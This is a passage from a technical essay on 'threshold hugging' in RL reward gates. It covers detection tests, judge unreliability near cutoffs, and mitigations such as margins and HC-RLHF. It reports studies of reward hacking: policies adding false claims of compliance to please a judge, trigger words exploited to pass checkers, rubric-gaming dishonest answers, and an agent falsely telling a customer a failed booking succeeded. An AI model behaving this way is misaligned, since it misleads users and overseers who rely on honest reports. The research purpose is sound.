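If output scores cluster at 0.7 because that is the cutoff, they should cluster near 0.8 when the cutoff moves to 0.8. If they stay near 0.7, the cluster has some other cause, such as a judge that tends to give that score. The test needs at least two training runs that differ only in the cutoff. A third run with no cutoff is a useful control.

Hou and colleagues' three token limits come close to this test and show why it matters. The run with a limit of 4,000 makes it much less likely that DeepScaleR uses its whole allowance, as its average of 1,880 tokens under a limit of 2,000 would suggest on its own. The distribution of lengths on each type of problem is missing.

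Tu and colleagues also varied a cutoff. Their reward for reasoning stops growing at a score of 4, and they tried caps of 3 and 5 too. With the base reward at 0.6, accuracy was 42.75% with a cap of 3, 45.65% with a cap of 4 and 42.75% with a cap of 5. They were looking for the most accurate setting, so they compared accuracy, not reasoning scores. A shift in the scores of correct answers from mostly 3s to mostly 4s as the cap rose from 3 to 4 would have been fairly direct evidence of hugging.

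Verma used the same logic to rule out a cutoff as the cause of a collapse. One training run collapsed at step 1,302 as outputs grew until they reached the maximum length. When Verma doubled the maximum, training still collapsed, at step 1,416, so Verma blamed the structure of the reward.

Molecule design is a convenient setting for this test outside language models. In a common task, a program tries to improve one property of a known molecule while keeping its similarity to the original above a required minimum. These goals conflict because the biggest improvements often require the biggest changes. A fixed formula computes the similarity, which removes judge error, and researchers can run the same task at several minimums. If average similarity stays slightly above the minimum as the minimum rises, the program is probably changing the molecule about as much as the minimum allows. If average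 similarity barely moves, something else is determining it. As with token limits, the similarity of each finished molecule is better evidence than the average.

A practical weakness of the test is that each cutoff needs its own training run, which must be long enough to approach the best policy. ThinkPrune's staged and direct runs differed by more than 1,000 tokens under the same final limit, much more than the difference between the direct runs with limits of 4,000 and 2,000. If a developer moves a cutoff once and sees little change, the reason may only be that training is unfinished. Repeating each run with several random seeds shows how much of the difference is noise.

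### Re-scoring with an independent judge

The first two tests show whether outputs gather at the cutoff, but not whether those that barely pass meet the real standard. To check that, a developer can have another judge, preferably a person or a model from a different family, rescore outputs from just above the cutoff without seeing the original scores.

The comparison needs a baseline, because some outputs that barely pass will fail a second check even if nothing went wrong in training. The right baseline is a set of the reference policy's outputs in the same narrow band of scores. If the second judge rejects 10% of those but 20% of the trained policy's outputs, a given score is weaker evidence of quality after training, and the trained policy is probably exploiting errors in the gate model. If the judge rejects 10% of both, the rate of false passes in that band hasn't changed, though there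 may be many more of them if the band now holds more outputs.

Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 20% one takes about 200 outputs from each policy, at the usual statistical standards of a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. All of them must come from the band near the cutoff, which may hold few of the reference policy's outputs.

Tu and colleagues ran a smaller check of this kind. They took 138 responses from three versions of their training, which differed in the hints given to the model, and re-scored them with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The original judge, o3-mini, had accepted 44 responses, while GPT-4o accepted 40 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted 37. All three judges ranked the versions in the same order. Tu and colleagues conclude that exploitation of the original judge could account for at most one extra correct answer in the version trained on hints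 written by o3-mini. The check supports the comparison between versions, as it was designed to do, but it is weaker evidence on whether training made o3-mini's verdicts less reliable, because it doesn't include the model's outputs from before training.

In the human audit, two of the researchers marked 25 responses without knowing which version had produced each one or how the judge had scored it. They agreed with o3-mini on 19 of 20 chosen at random, though with a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 76% to 99%. They also agreed with o3-mini on four of five responses on which it and GPT-4o had disagreed.

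Those five responses suggest how to apply the test to a yes-or-no gate, which gives no score to show how close an output is to the cutoff. A developer could use disagreement between judges instead, by tracking the share of the training judge's accepted outputs that a second judge rejects. If the policy is learning to write proofs that only just convince the training judge, that share should grow during training even while the recorded pass rate improves.

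## Why is a gate model least reliable near its cutoff?

A gate model is least reliable near its cutoff because small scoring errors can change whether an output passes, and training can favour outputs that pass because of those errors.

### Small errors and wrong verdicts

A gate model can be equally accurate at every score and still make most of its wrong decisions near the cutoff, because a small scoring error there is enough to change the decision. Suppose the cutoff is 0.6. If the model gives 0.61 to an output with a true quality of 0.59, it is off by only 0.02 but passes an output that should fail. If it gives 0.95 to an output with a true quality of 0.75, it is off by 0.2 but its decision is still correct.

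To see how large the effect is, suppose that a gate score equals the output's true quality plus a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. If slightly better and slightly worse outputs are equally common, the true quality of an output with score s follows a bell curve centred on s, with the same standard deviation. The chance that the output meets the standard is

Φ((s − τ)/σ)

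where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Good outputs are often rare, which lowers the chance of a true pass. Suppose that true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that σ and the cutoff are both 1. Only 16% of outputs meet the standard. Outputs that score 1 have an average true quality of 0.5, because ordinary outputs with errors that raised their scores outnumber good ones. The table gives the chance of a true pass in both cases.

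| Gate score | Nearby qualities equally common | Good outputs rare |
|---|---|---|
| At the cutoff | 50% | 24% |
| σ above the cutoff | 84% | 50% |
| 2σ above the cutoff | 98% | 76% |

Threshold hugging increases false passes even if the gate model stays the same. In the earlier example, scores were uniform before training, the cutoff was 0.6, and the trained policy's scores clustered above the cutoff, exceeding it by 0.05 on average. Let σ also be 0.05. Before training, about 5% of passing outputs are false passes, because most score well above the cutoff. After training, 24% are, although an output with a given score is no more likely to be a false pass than before.

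Most of these false passes fall only slightly short of the true standard. Among those that score exactly 0.6, the average shortfall is 0.04. That may be tolerable if quality declines gradually around the cutoff, but it is a bigger problem if the cutoff marks the point at which an answer becomes usable for harm.

### Judges on close calls

The most direct test of this model would measure how often a judge is right at each distance from its cutoff. Zhu (2026) comes close in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu built 210 short science answers, each containing a known subset of ten required points, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 which points each answer made. On the 180 answers with usable judge output, the judge got 4.7% of the individual points wrong, accepting 10.4% of the missing points and rejecting only 0.1% of those present.

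Zhu then used the totals as a gate. The judge's verdicts were right 96.1% of the time with a pass mark of four points, 92.8% with five, 90.0% with six and 91.7% with seven. Its decisions on individual points were the same in all four cases. Answers averaged 5.45 correct points, so accuracy was lowest when the pass mark fell where answers were most common.

These error rates suggest how accuracy changes with distance from the cutoff. Suppose the pass mark is six and the judge accepts each missing point with a probability of 10.4%, independently of the others. An answer with five correct points then passes 42% of the time, one with four passes 12% of the time, and one with three passes 3% of the time. Given the spread of scores in Zhu's answers, about 9–10% of all verdicts would be wrong, close to the 10.0% that Zhu measured. About three-quarters of those errors would be on answers exactly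 one point short. This is only a rough check, because the real errors clustered by question and so were not independent.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested 60 judge designs (ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort) on 600 answers to very difficult exam questions. All 60 gave the same verdict on 429 answers, and at least 90% of them agreed on another 124. For the other 47, the researchers decided the correct verdict by hand. Judges were right on 94–98% of the 124 answers with near-agreement but only 62–66% of the 47 ambiguous ones. Since overall accuracy was 96.5%, those 47 answers, 8% of the total, account for about four-fifths of all errors.

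Part of this gap follows from the definitions. The majority verdict was treated as correct for the near-agreed answers, so accuracy on them could not fall below 90%. Accuracy on the ambiguous answers had to be below 90%, because no verdict had that much support, but it was much lower than the definition requires. However, an ambiguous answer isn't quite the same as one close to a cutoff, because an exam answer is either right or wrong and the judges had no score to compare with a threshold.

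When judges repeat the same judgement, their changes of verdict are also concentrated in a minority of cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges repeatedly chose the better of two responses on 29 tasks. They changed their verdicts about 14% of the time on average, but on many tasks they never did, and on others the choice was close to a coin toss. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped only 0.13–0.24% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5–10%. But on the items where a judge's verdict changed at all, two runs disagreed 34–40% of the time, whichever the judge.

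A judge can be consistent and still wrong. The model that hardly ever changed its verdict there also accepted one missing point in ten in Zhu's test. The tasks differ, so the two results can't be combined directly, but they show why running a judge several times and averaging may not help. Averaging reduces errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that the judge repeats.

In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) describe a judge that repeatedly made the same error near a cutoff. The prompt required the letter "p" to appear at least 15 times, and the judge compared a response that had 16 with one that had 13. It could only read the responses, and it preferred the one with 13 in all six comparisons, regardless of their order. It once claimed that only that response met the requirement. A second judge, which could run a program to count the letters, was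 right every time. Liu and Wang chose this case as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how common such errors are.

### How many passes are false

Two judges with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how many failing outputs they pass. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that a more detailed prompt lowered the share of a judge's errors that were false passes by 28.9 percentage points, and that switching models could change that share by up to 56.1 points, even though accuracy rarely changed much.

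*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges wrongly pass failed attempts by agents, which are systems that click and type their way through tasks on websites. The judge from a benchmark called WebVoyager passed at least 45% of failed attempts, and a newer one, WebJudge, passed at least 22%. WebVoyager's judge had originally agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks. Both WebVoyager figures can be true, because if agents succeed three-quarters of the time, a judge that passes every success and 45% of failures agrees with people 89% of the time.

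Rosset and colleagues built a verifier that checks each requirement against the most relevant screenshots instead of relying on what the agent claims to have done. It passed only 1–8% of failures. They tested it on their own benchmark, but the result suggests that much of the false-pass rate comes from how people build judges, not from how hard the task is.

How far a pass can be trusted also depends on the share of outputs that are truly good, as in the calculation above. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tested two sets of judging instructions on 62 customer-service attempts, of which only 10 had succeeded. With generic instructions, the judge passed 11 attempts, including 2 real successes. With instructions refined on labelled examples, it passed 8, also including 2 real successes, so at least three-quarters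 of the passes were false under either set.

The refined instructions reduced false passes from 9 to 6 out of 52 failures. That is a third fewer, not roughly half as the paper describes, and the difference between the two judges is not statistically significant. The judge had only 7 billion parameters, so a stronger model would probably do better.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a language-model verifier for mathematics that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If half of a policy's answers are right, about 71% of the answers this verifier accepts are right. If only a fifth are right, that figure drops to 38%. A simple rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so it would be a much safer gate.

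### Training selects favourable errors

Selection turns these random errors into a bias. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a calculation for a system that accepts a change whenever it measures an improvement. Suppose a change makes things worse by an amount e, and the measurement error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of e. The system accepts the change only if the error is greater than e, which happens 16% of the time. The average error among accepted changes is 1.53e, so they appear on average to improve things by 0.53e when they actually make things worse by e.

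The winner's curse, also called the optimizer's curse, applies to outputs that pass a gate too. But on its own it doesn't make a trained policy's outputs worse than other outputs with the same score, because the table of true-pass probabilities already accounts for lucky scoring errors. If the gated reward depends only on the gate score, the formula for the best policy treats all outputs with the same score alike, so the mix of good and bad outputs at that score doesn't change.

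The mix changes when the gated reward depends on what the output contains. For example, a chatbot answering a risky chemistry question might include a dangerous detail that the safety judge misses. The answer gets the same safety score as a harmless one, but earns more for helpfulness because it is more useful to the user. The judge's mistake therefore leads training to favour the dangerous answer.

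The earlier example can show how much this matters. Let the gated reward be 1 − q, where q is true quality, instead of 1 − s. At a given score, true quality follows a bell curve centred on that score. The reward multiplies this curve by exp(−q/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The curve keeps its shape but moves down by

σ²/β

With σ and β both at 0.05, the shift is 0.05, or one σ. This lowers an output's chance of truly passing from 50% to 16% at the cutoff, from 84% to 50% at one σ above it, and from 98% to 84% at two σ above it.

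The table compares false passes in the three versions of the example. A histogram of gate scores would look the same for the last two rows.

| Policy | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|
| Before training | 5% |
| After training, with reward falling as the gate score rises | 24% |
| After training, with reward falling as true quality rises | 54% |

The shift depends on the square of the scoring error, so halving the gate model's error would reduce the shift by three-quarters. A weaker KL penalty increases it. In this example the average excess above the cutoff is β, so true quality falls further below the score when the pile is narrower. A narrow pile is therefore a reason to distrust the passing scores in it, at least when the gated reward conflicts with true quality.

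### The same bias in cost estimates

In control tasks, selection can make an estimate wrong in a predictable direction. Many methods train a critic, a model that predicts the future cost of each action. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 25, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 5 too high or 5 too low, with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 20 three-quarters of the time and 30 otherwise, so it averages 22.5. Each action's estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is on average 2.5 too low. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate averages about 20.

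Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, apply this argument to policies trained with a critic. Let π be the policy that a training update would produce with exact costs, and π̂ the one it produces with the critic's estimates. Write C for the true average cost and Ĉ for the estimate. When the update is trying to reduce cost, the reasoning is

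Ĉ(π̂) ≤ Ĉ(π) ≤ C(π) ≤ C(π̂)

The left and right inequalities hold because each update moves towards the policy with the lowest cost by the measure that update uses. The middle one is an assumption that the critic doesn't overestimate the cost of π on average. Together, the three inequalities imply that the critic underestimates the cost of the policy that training produces.

Gao and colleagues also checked this by comparing the critic's estimates with average costs over 1,000 episodes. The estimates for both CPO and PID Lagrangian were consistently too low across several environments. Their method, MICE, adds a cost near states that have been unsafe in the past.

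The final average cost can still end up within the limit despite an underestimate like this. A Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty using the cost that the simulator counts, so the penalty rises if the critic's errors let the policy exceed the limit. That may be why PID Lagrangian still finished close to its limit on most tasks in the 2026 comparison. A language-model gate usually has no exact count to correct it this way.

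### Does this happen to language models?

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained the same policy for 150 steps against each of several weakened verifiers, while an exact verifier scored every output without affecting training. Under one weakened verifier, the reported score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Under a language-model judge, however, the true score rose to 0.865, almost the same as the average of 0.871 from training against the exact verifier.

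An imperfect judge doesn't always lead to worse outputs. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger may stop progress or reverse it. They describe controlled experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word. With "python" as the trigger, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. With "Certainly" as the trigger, it levelled off at 64.3%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger brought and how often the policy produced it before training.

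A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without reference answers, that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from one generator but only 17% from a stronger one. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a smaller drop. Their judge had a macro-F1 of 0.835 on held-out responses from the sources it had trained on, and 0.741 on responses from two other models. Macro-F1 combines false passes and false rejections and has a maximum of 1. Both scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, which supplied the correct labels.

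Both results compare different generators, but the concern here is one policy that changes as it trains. Gupta and Joshi believe that fixed test sets may understate how often a policy finds exploitable errors, but they found no direct measurement of this in reinforcement learning. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, explains that a margin set from test data gives its promised protection only if later outputs come from the same pool as the test outputs, and that training a policy against the verifier changes the pool.

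### Policies that claim to comply

Liu and Wang trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several reward models and tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. One of the reward models, Rubric-ARM, reads responses and compares them against written criteria. After training with Rubric-ARM, the policy ended 133 responses with a summary or self-assessment, up from 10 before training, and explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions in 56, up from 1.

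The claims were not a sign of better answers, since the share of prompts on which the policy followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, rose by 9.1 points, but by only 2.5 after adjusting for style.

A looser version of the IFEval score, which ignores some formatting and extra lines at the start or end of a response, rose slightly, from 74.5% to 75.4%. The losses may have come from the added text breaking instructions, for instance about length or how a response should end, while the rest of the answer was about as compliant as before.

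This is good evidence that a policy can learn to produce text that appeals to a judge, but it isn't a case of threshold hugging, because Rubric-ARM compares pairs of responses and its reward has no cutoff. A judge that only reads responses doesn't always lead to this behaviour. Training with Rubric-RM, a similar reward model, led to just one explicit claim of compliance, and strict accuracy rose to 75.0%. Policies trained with Liu and Wang's own reward model, which can run a program to count words, made at most two such claims.

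Claims like these would matter most for responses that nearly pass a gate. Suppose the cutoff is 0.6 and a sentence asserting compliance adds 0.03 to the gate score. The sentence would make a response that scores 0.58 pass, but it wouldn't change the outcome for one that scores 0.3 or 0.9. A policy that could pass honestly by being somewhat less helpful could add the sentence instead and stay as helpful as before.

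### Are very high scores more trustworthy?

The calculations above assume that errors follow a bell curve of the same width at every score. Under that assumption, a score far above the cutoff is almost certainly a true pass. The assumption may be wrong, because a gate model is trained on few outputs with very high scores and may be least accurate there.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 outputs, 5 are excellent and score above 0.95, while 10 poor ones contain a phrase that makes the judge give them 0.95 or more. Two-thirds of the outputs in the highest band are then false passes, more than the 50% at the cutoff in the simple model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example, in which an output with a 2% chance of appearing before training has the highest reward and the lowest true quality, even though reward and quality mostly agree on the other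 outputs.

Training can move a policy towards outputs that the gate model scores wrongly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, in which the scoring errors are on rare, low-quality ones. As optimisation strengthens, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. Picking the highest-scoring output from a growing number of samples eventually reduces true reward to 0.10. If the largest error is on an output that is already common, true reward falls from the start.

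Even an accurate model does not prevent this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a prediction model is accurate and well calibrated on data from a randomised experiment, but the option it rates highest achieves nothing in reality because it lies where data are sparse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the general point that optimisation can exploit a model's errors even when the model fits its training data very well.

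Real judges give high scores to bad outputs. In Quinn and colleagues' test, the generic judge passed three failed attempts with scores of 0.85 to 0.90, and the refined judge caught all three. In one, the booking system had rejected the payment, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) studies a different source of high scores, the scoring criteria. Its questions ask for conclusions that the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to say so. One model writes the criteria, another writes an answer designed to score well on them, and a judge scores that answer against an honest one. One question asked for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence included no prevention trials. The criteria treated the missing evidence as a probability of zero, so "0.0%" scored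 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Across 150 questions, the dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one 8–26% of the time, depending on which model wrote the criteria. These rates also depend on the model that decides whether an answer is dishonest. For the same 45 answers and scores, three versions of that check gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67%. The ivermectin case is still a clear false pass, and a more careful judge would not have prevented it, because the judge applied the criteria as written.

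When a gate model's errors are large and systematic, high scores can be less trustworthy than scores near the cutoff. A gate gives a policy less reason to seek high scores than a reward that keeps growing with the score. But if a phrase or trick gives any output a high score, a policy can use it to pass the gate without giving up any of the gated reward. Its scores would then cluster near the top, and it would appear to pass by a comfortable margin.

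Xie and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they used judges of four sizes as reward models. The two largest judges were the most accurate on fixed test responses, but the second smallest produced the best policy. The researchers suggest that the larger judges scored the policy's outputs so close to the maximum that the scores barely distinguished good outputs from bad ones.

A developer who uses an independent judge to re-score only outputs from just above the cutoff will find the many small errors that noise produces there, but can miss a trick that sends scores to the top of the scale. The sample should therefore include some of the highest-scoring outputs, especially if such scores have become more common during training.

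## What reduces threshold hugging, and at what cost?

When outputs pile up just above a cutoff, designers can move the pile, usually by training against a stricter cutoff than the one that matters, or break it up by changing the reward so that the policy no longer gains by staying just above the cutoff. Moving the pile is often enough if the concern is false passes. A designer who values scores well above the cutoff for their own sake has to give up more of the gated reward.

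### A stricter cutoff moves the pile

Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, measured how much margins reduce performance in a real problem, the design of two telecommunications satellites that share a rocket. The goal was to maximise the working life of the first satellite, which needs propellant to hold its position in orbit. The main limits were on launch mass, each satellite's electric propellant, and the time each satellite takes to reach its final orbit.

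Sapin and colleagues first optimized the design without accounting for uncertainty. The best design lasted 20.43 years and sat exactly at two limits, the first satellite's climb time and its propellant. They then added random errors to 18 quantities, such as measured mass and thruster efficiency, and simulated the design 10,000 times on a fast approximation of the full model. The design violated those two limits in 50.45% and 50.30% of the simulations. It essentially never violated the other three limits, which it had met with some margin.

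Next, they tightened the two binding limits by one, two and three standard deviations and searched for the best design again each time.

| Design | Climb time over limit | Propellant over limit | Lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 50.45% | 50.30% | 20.43 |
| Margin of 1 standard deviation | 17.70% | 16.39% | 20.08 |
| Margin of 2 | 1.46% | 1.89% | 19.74 |
| Margin of 3 | 0.00% | 0.01% | 19.41 |
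| Uncertainty modelled directly | 0.00% | 0.26% | 20.09 |

Each standard deviation of margin shortens lifetime by about four months. The first standard deviation lowers each failure rate by about 33 percentage points, the second by about 15, and the third by less than 2.

The last row comes from a method that caps the probability of breaking each limit and re-estimates that probability at every step of the search, instead of using margins chosen in advance. Each step took roughly 100 times as long. Sapin and colleagues report that the method cut the loss of lifetime by 66% compared with a margin of three standard deviations.

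That saving is hard to explain. If propellant use breaks its limit 0.26% of the time, its average should be about 2.8 standard deviations below the limit. Unless the spread had changed, this design would also satisfy the limits with a margin of two standard deviations, so the search with those margins should have found a lifetime of at least 20.09 years, but it found 19.74. Either the new design cut the spread in propellant use to about a third, or the searches with margins stopped short of their best designs. The trade-off in the other rows is better supported, because the failure rates are close to what a bell curve predicts.

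The same trade-off applies to a reward gate. In the running example, the true standard is 0.6, the gate model's random error has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the gated reward falls by as much as the score rises. The table shows the effect of making the training cutoff stricter than the standard. The last column assumes the policy exploits scoring errors.

| Training cutoff | Average gated reward | False passes, random errors only | False passes, exploited errors |
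|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 24% | 54% |
| 0.65 | 0.30 | 6% | 24% |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.6% | 6% |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

In this example, exploitation uses up exactly one standard deviation of margin and raises the average gated reward by 0.05 in every row. The pile of gate scores is equally wide at each cutoff, so adding a margin doesn't make their histogram look less crowded. A margin also doesn't help against a trick that raises bad outputs' scores to 0.95.

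### How large should the margin be?

A margin measured in standard deviations is reliable only if the standard deviation is estimated well. *Cutting the Double Loop* (del Rosario, Fenrich and Iaccarino, 2018) shows this with the simple task of choosing the wall thickness of a cylinder under tension when the material's strength is known only from tests on a limited number of samples. If the designer treats the estimates as exact, the thickness approaches the right value as the number of samples grows, but at realistic sample sizes too many designs are too thin.

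The fixed US rules for commercial aircraft combine a cautious estimate of strength with a load factor of 1.5, and neither number depends on the failure rate the designer wants. The rules gave walls thicker than necessary when the target was one failure in 100, and did not meet a target of one in ten million. Instead, del Rosario and colleagues add just enough margin to meet the target at a chosen level of confidence.

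A developer who estimates the standard deviation of a gate model's error from 20 outputs labelled by people will get a figure at least 22% too low about one time in ten. A margin of two estimated standard deviations is then at most 1.57 actual ones, so an output at the training cutoff has at least a 5.9% chance of failing the true standard, instead of the intended 2.3%.

### Stricter limits in control tasks

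In simulated control tasks, whether a stricter limit helps depends on the training algorithm. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tried to train policies that never do anything unsafe in Safety Gym. With a cost limit of zero, both Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian oscillated around the limit and still had some violations after training had settled. They therefore tried limits of −0.1 and −1.0, which no policy can meet because cost can't go below zero.

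With a cost limit of −0.1, CPO came close to zero violations, and with a limit of −1.0 it reached zero, but its reward dropped sharply. CPO considers only cost whenever the policy is over the limit, and the policy is always over a negative limit. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero. He et al. attribute this to the penalty at each update staying about the same under a negative limit.

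Changing the cost itself worked better with PPO-Lagrangian. The new cost penalized the robot for every step nearer to a hazard, before any violation occurred. PPO-Lagrangian then reached nearly zero violations with good reward, but CPO's reward fell again. The final method, AutoCost, searches for a suitable extra cost automatically. It trains policies with 50 random cost functions, keeps the best tenth, alters them at random and repeats. The cost function it found on one task gave zero violations with both algorithms on other tasks, robots and obstacles, with reward comparable to that of the original methods. The search needs enough computing time to train a policy for every candidate.

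A margin can shrink during training. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) analyses such margins and derives the expected trade-off, in which a larger margin reduces violations but loses more reward. Shrinking the margin makes sense when it covers estimation error, because that error also falls as data accumulate.

### A margin against sampling error

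Developers estimate a language model's average cost from a sample of responses, so a policy that seems to be at its limit may actually be over it. HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deals with this in two steps. First, training uses a deliberately pessimistic limit:

average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

The factor K depends on the number of responses in a training batch, B, and the number of prompts held out for a later test, n. At the 10% error rate in the experiments,

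K ≈ 4 · 1.3/√B + 2 · 1.3/√n

If B is 64, n is 4,000 and costs have a standard deviation of 10, then K is about 0.69 and the average cost has to be about 7 below the limit.

In the second step, HC-RLHF tests the trained model on the held-out prompts. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost and returns the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model. In the same example, the bound is only 0.2 above the measured average, so a model that meets the training limit should pass easily.

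The pessimistic limit also changes the penalty on individual responses. An extra unit of cost lowers a response's reward by

λ · (1 + K · (C − average cost)/(standard deviation of cost))

where C is the response's own cost. The riskiest responses therefore face a steeper penalty than under Safe RLHF. With K at 0.69, a response more than 1.45 standard deviations below the average loses reward if it becomes safer still. This weakens the incentive to make up for unsafe responses with extremely safe ones, though it doesn't remove it.

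The researchers compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF using the same reward and cost models. They plotted the reward and cost of each test response from two 3-billion-parameter models, and HC-RLHF had fewer responses with a cost above 0. They used the plots to compare harmful responses and did not examine whether responses piled up just below 0.

GPT-4 compared the two Llama3.2-3B models' answers to 100 prompts. On helpfulness, it preferred HC-RLHF's answer 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times, with 15 ties. On harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF's answer 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. The helpfulness lead is unlikely to be chance, but the harmlessness lead is borderline. Since a stricter limit should lower helpfulness, the gain suggests that the runs differed in something besides the margin, possibly the training algorithm, which is simpler in HC-RLHF than in the original Safe RLHF.

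HC-RLHF returned no unsafe models in 30 trials with a smaller model. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, just under the promised maximum of 10%. In a separate test of five limits, tried once each, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five.

The guarantee covers only sampling error. The same cost model scores the training responses and the held-out ones, so a policy that has learned to exploit its errors will pass the test too. "Safe" means only that the average learned cost is within the limit. The limit of 0 also has no fixed meaning, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons between responses, and adding 10 to every cost would leave every comparison unchanged. Safe RLHF avoided this problem by using separate safety labels. The researchers note that the guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts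 in training and in use, an assumption that would fail if users rephrased harmful requests.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, which sorts the costs of the trained and reference policies from lowest to highest, compares them position by position, and requires the total improvement to reach a set amount. RAD produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, including on prompts from a different collection, and stayed competitive on helpfulness.

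However, the total counts only the positions where the trained policy improves. Suppose half the reference policy's responses cost −10 and half cost +5, and training changes these to −30 and +8. The first half improves by 20, so the total improvement is 10, even though the harmful half got worse. Designers who want to control the worst responses therefore need the weighted version of RAD, which can put all the weight on the highest costs.

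### A random cutoff

Drawing the cutoff at random may not stop a trained policy from settling just above it, because the policy learns from its average reward over many draws and doesn't have to identify the cutoff in each one. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) argues for randomness in the case of people who alter their applications to get a favourable decision. If the decision rule is random, they don't know which version to game.

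Take the one-output example, in which a pass earns 1 − s and a fail earns −1. Instead of a cutoff of 0.6, draw one between 0.5 and 0.7 for each output, with every value equally likely. An output that scores s in this range passes with probability 5 · (s − 0.5), so its expected reward is

5 · (s − 0.5) · (2 − s) − 1

The expected reward is −0.3 at a score of 0.6, about 0.01 at 0.65 and 0.3 at 0.7. Above 0.7 every output passes, and the reward falls as the score rises. The best score is therefore 0.7, the same as with a fixed cutoff of 0.7, so the randomness has the same effect as a margin of 0.1. With a KL penalty at β = 0.05, about 15% of outputs would score slightly below 0.7 and the rest would pile up above it.

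The best score can be below the top of the cutoff range if the penalty for failing is small and the range is wide. If a fail earns 0 and the cutoff ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, the best score is 0.7, where an output passes 75% of the time. Outputs then pile up at 0.7 instead, and a quarter of them fail.

To remove threshold hugging, the chance of passing has to rise so slowly with the score that a higher score isn't worth the effort. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, prove that rules of this kind are the most efficient in many cases, counting both wrong decisions and the effort that qualified people waste on gaming. In one of their examples, people have scores from 1 to 100, those with 50 or more are qualified, and each point of artificial improvement takes effort equal to a third of the value of passing. A cutoff of 52 gives perfect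 decisions, because people at 49 would need effort equal to the full value of passing to reach it. But people at 50 and 51 also have to raise their scores, even though they are already qualified. With one person at each score, their wasted effort adds up to the value of passing once.

Suppose instead that people pass with probability one-third at 49, two-thirds at 50, and 1 at 51 or above. Each extra point is now worth no more than the effort it takes, so nobody raises their score. The expected number of wrong decisions is two-thirds, which is less than the effort wasted under the cutoff of 52.

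This works because gaming takes a lot of effort relative to the benefit of passing, so the chance of passing can climb from 0 to 1 within three points. In the reward-gate example, all scores s up to 0.7 would earn the same expected reward of 0.3 only if the chance of passing were 1.3/(2 − s). That would remove the pile, but the gate would pass 65% of outputs that score 0 and 87% of those that score 0.5, so it would no longer keep out bad outputs.

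Braverman and Garg also point out that random rules are unstable. Once nobody games the rule, the institution does better with a sharp cutoff at 50, and people start gaming it again. A developer can avoid this problem by fixing the rule in the training code.

### Extra credit above the cutoff

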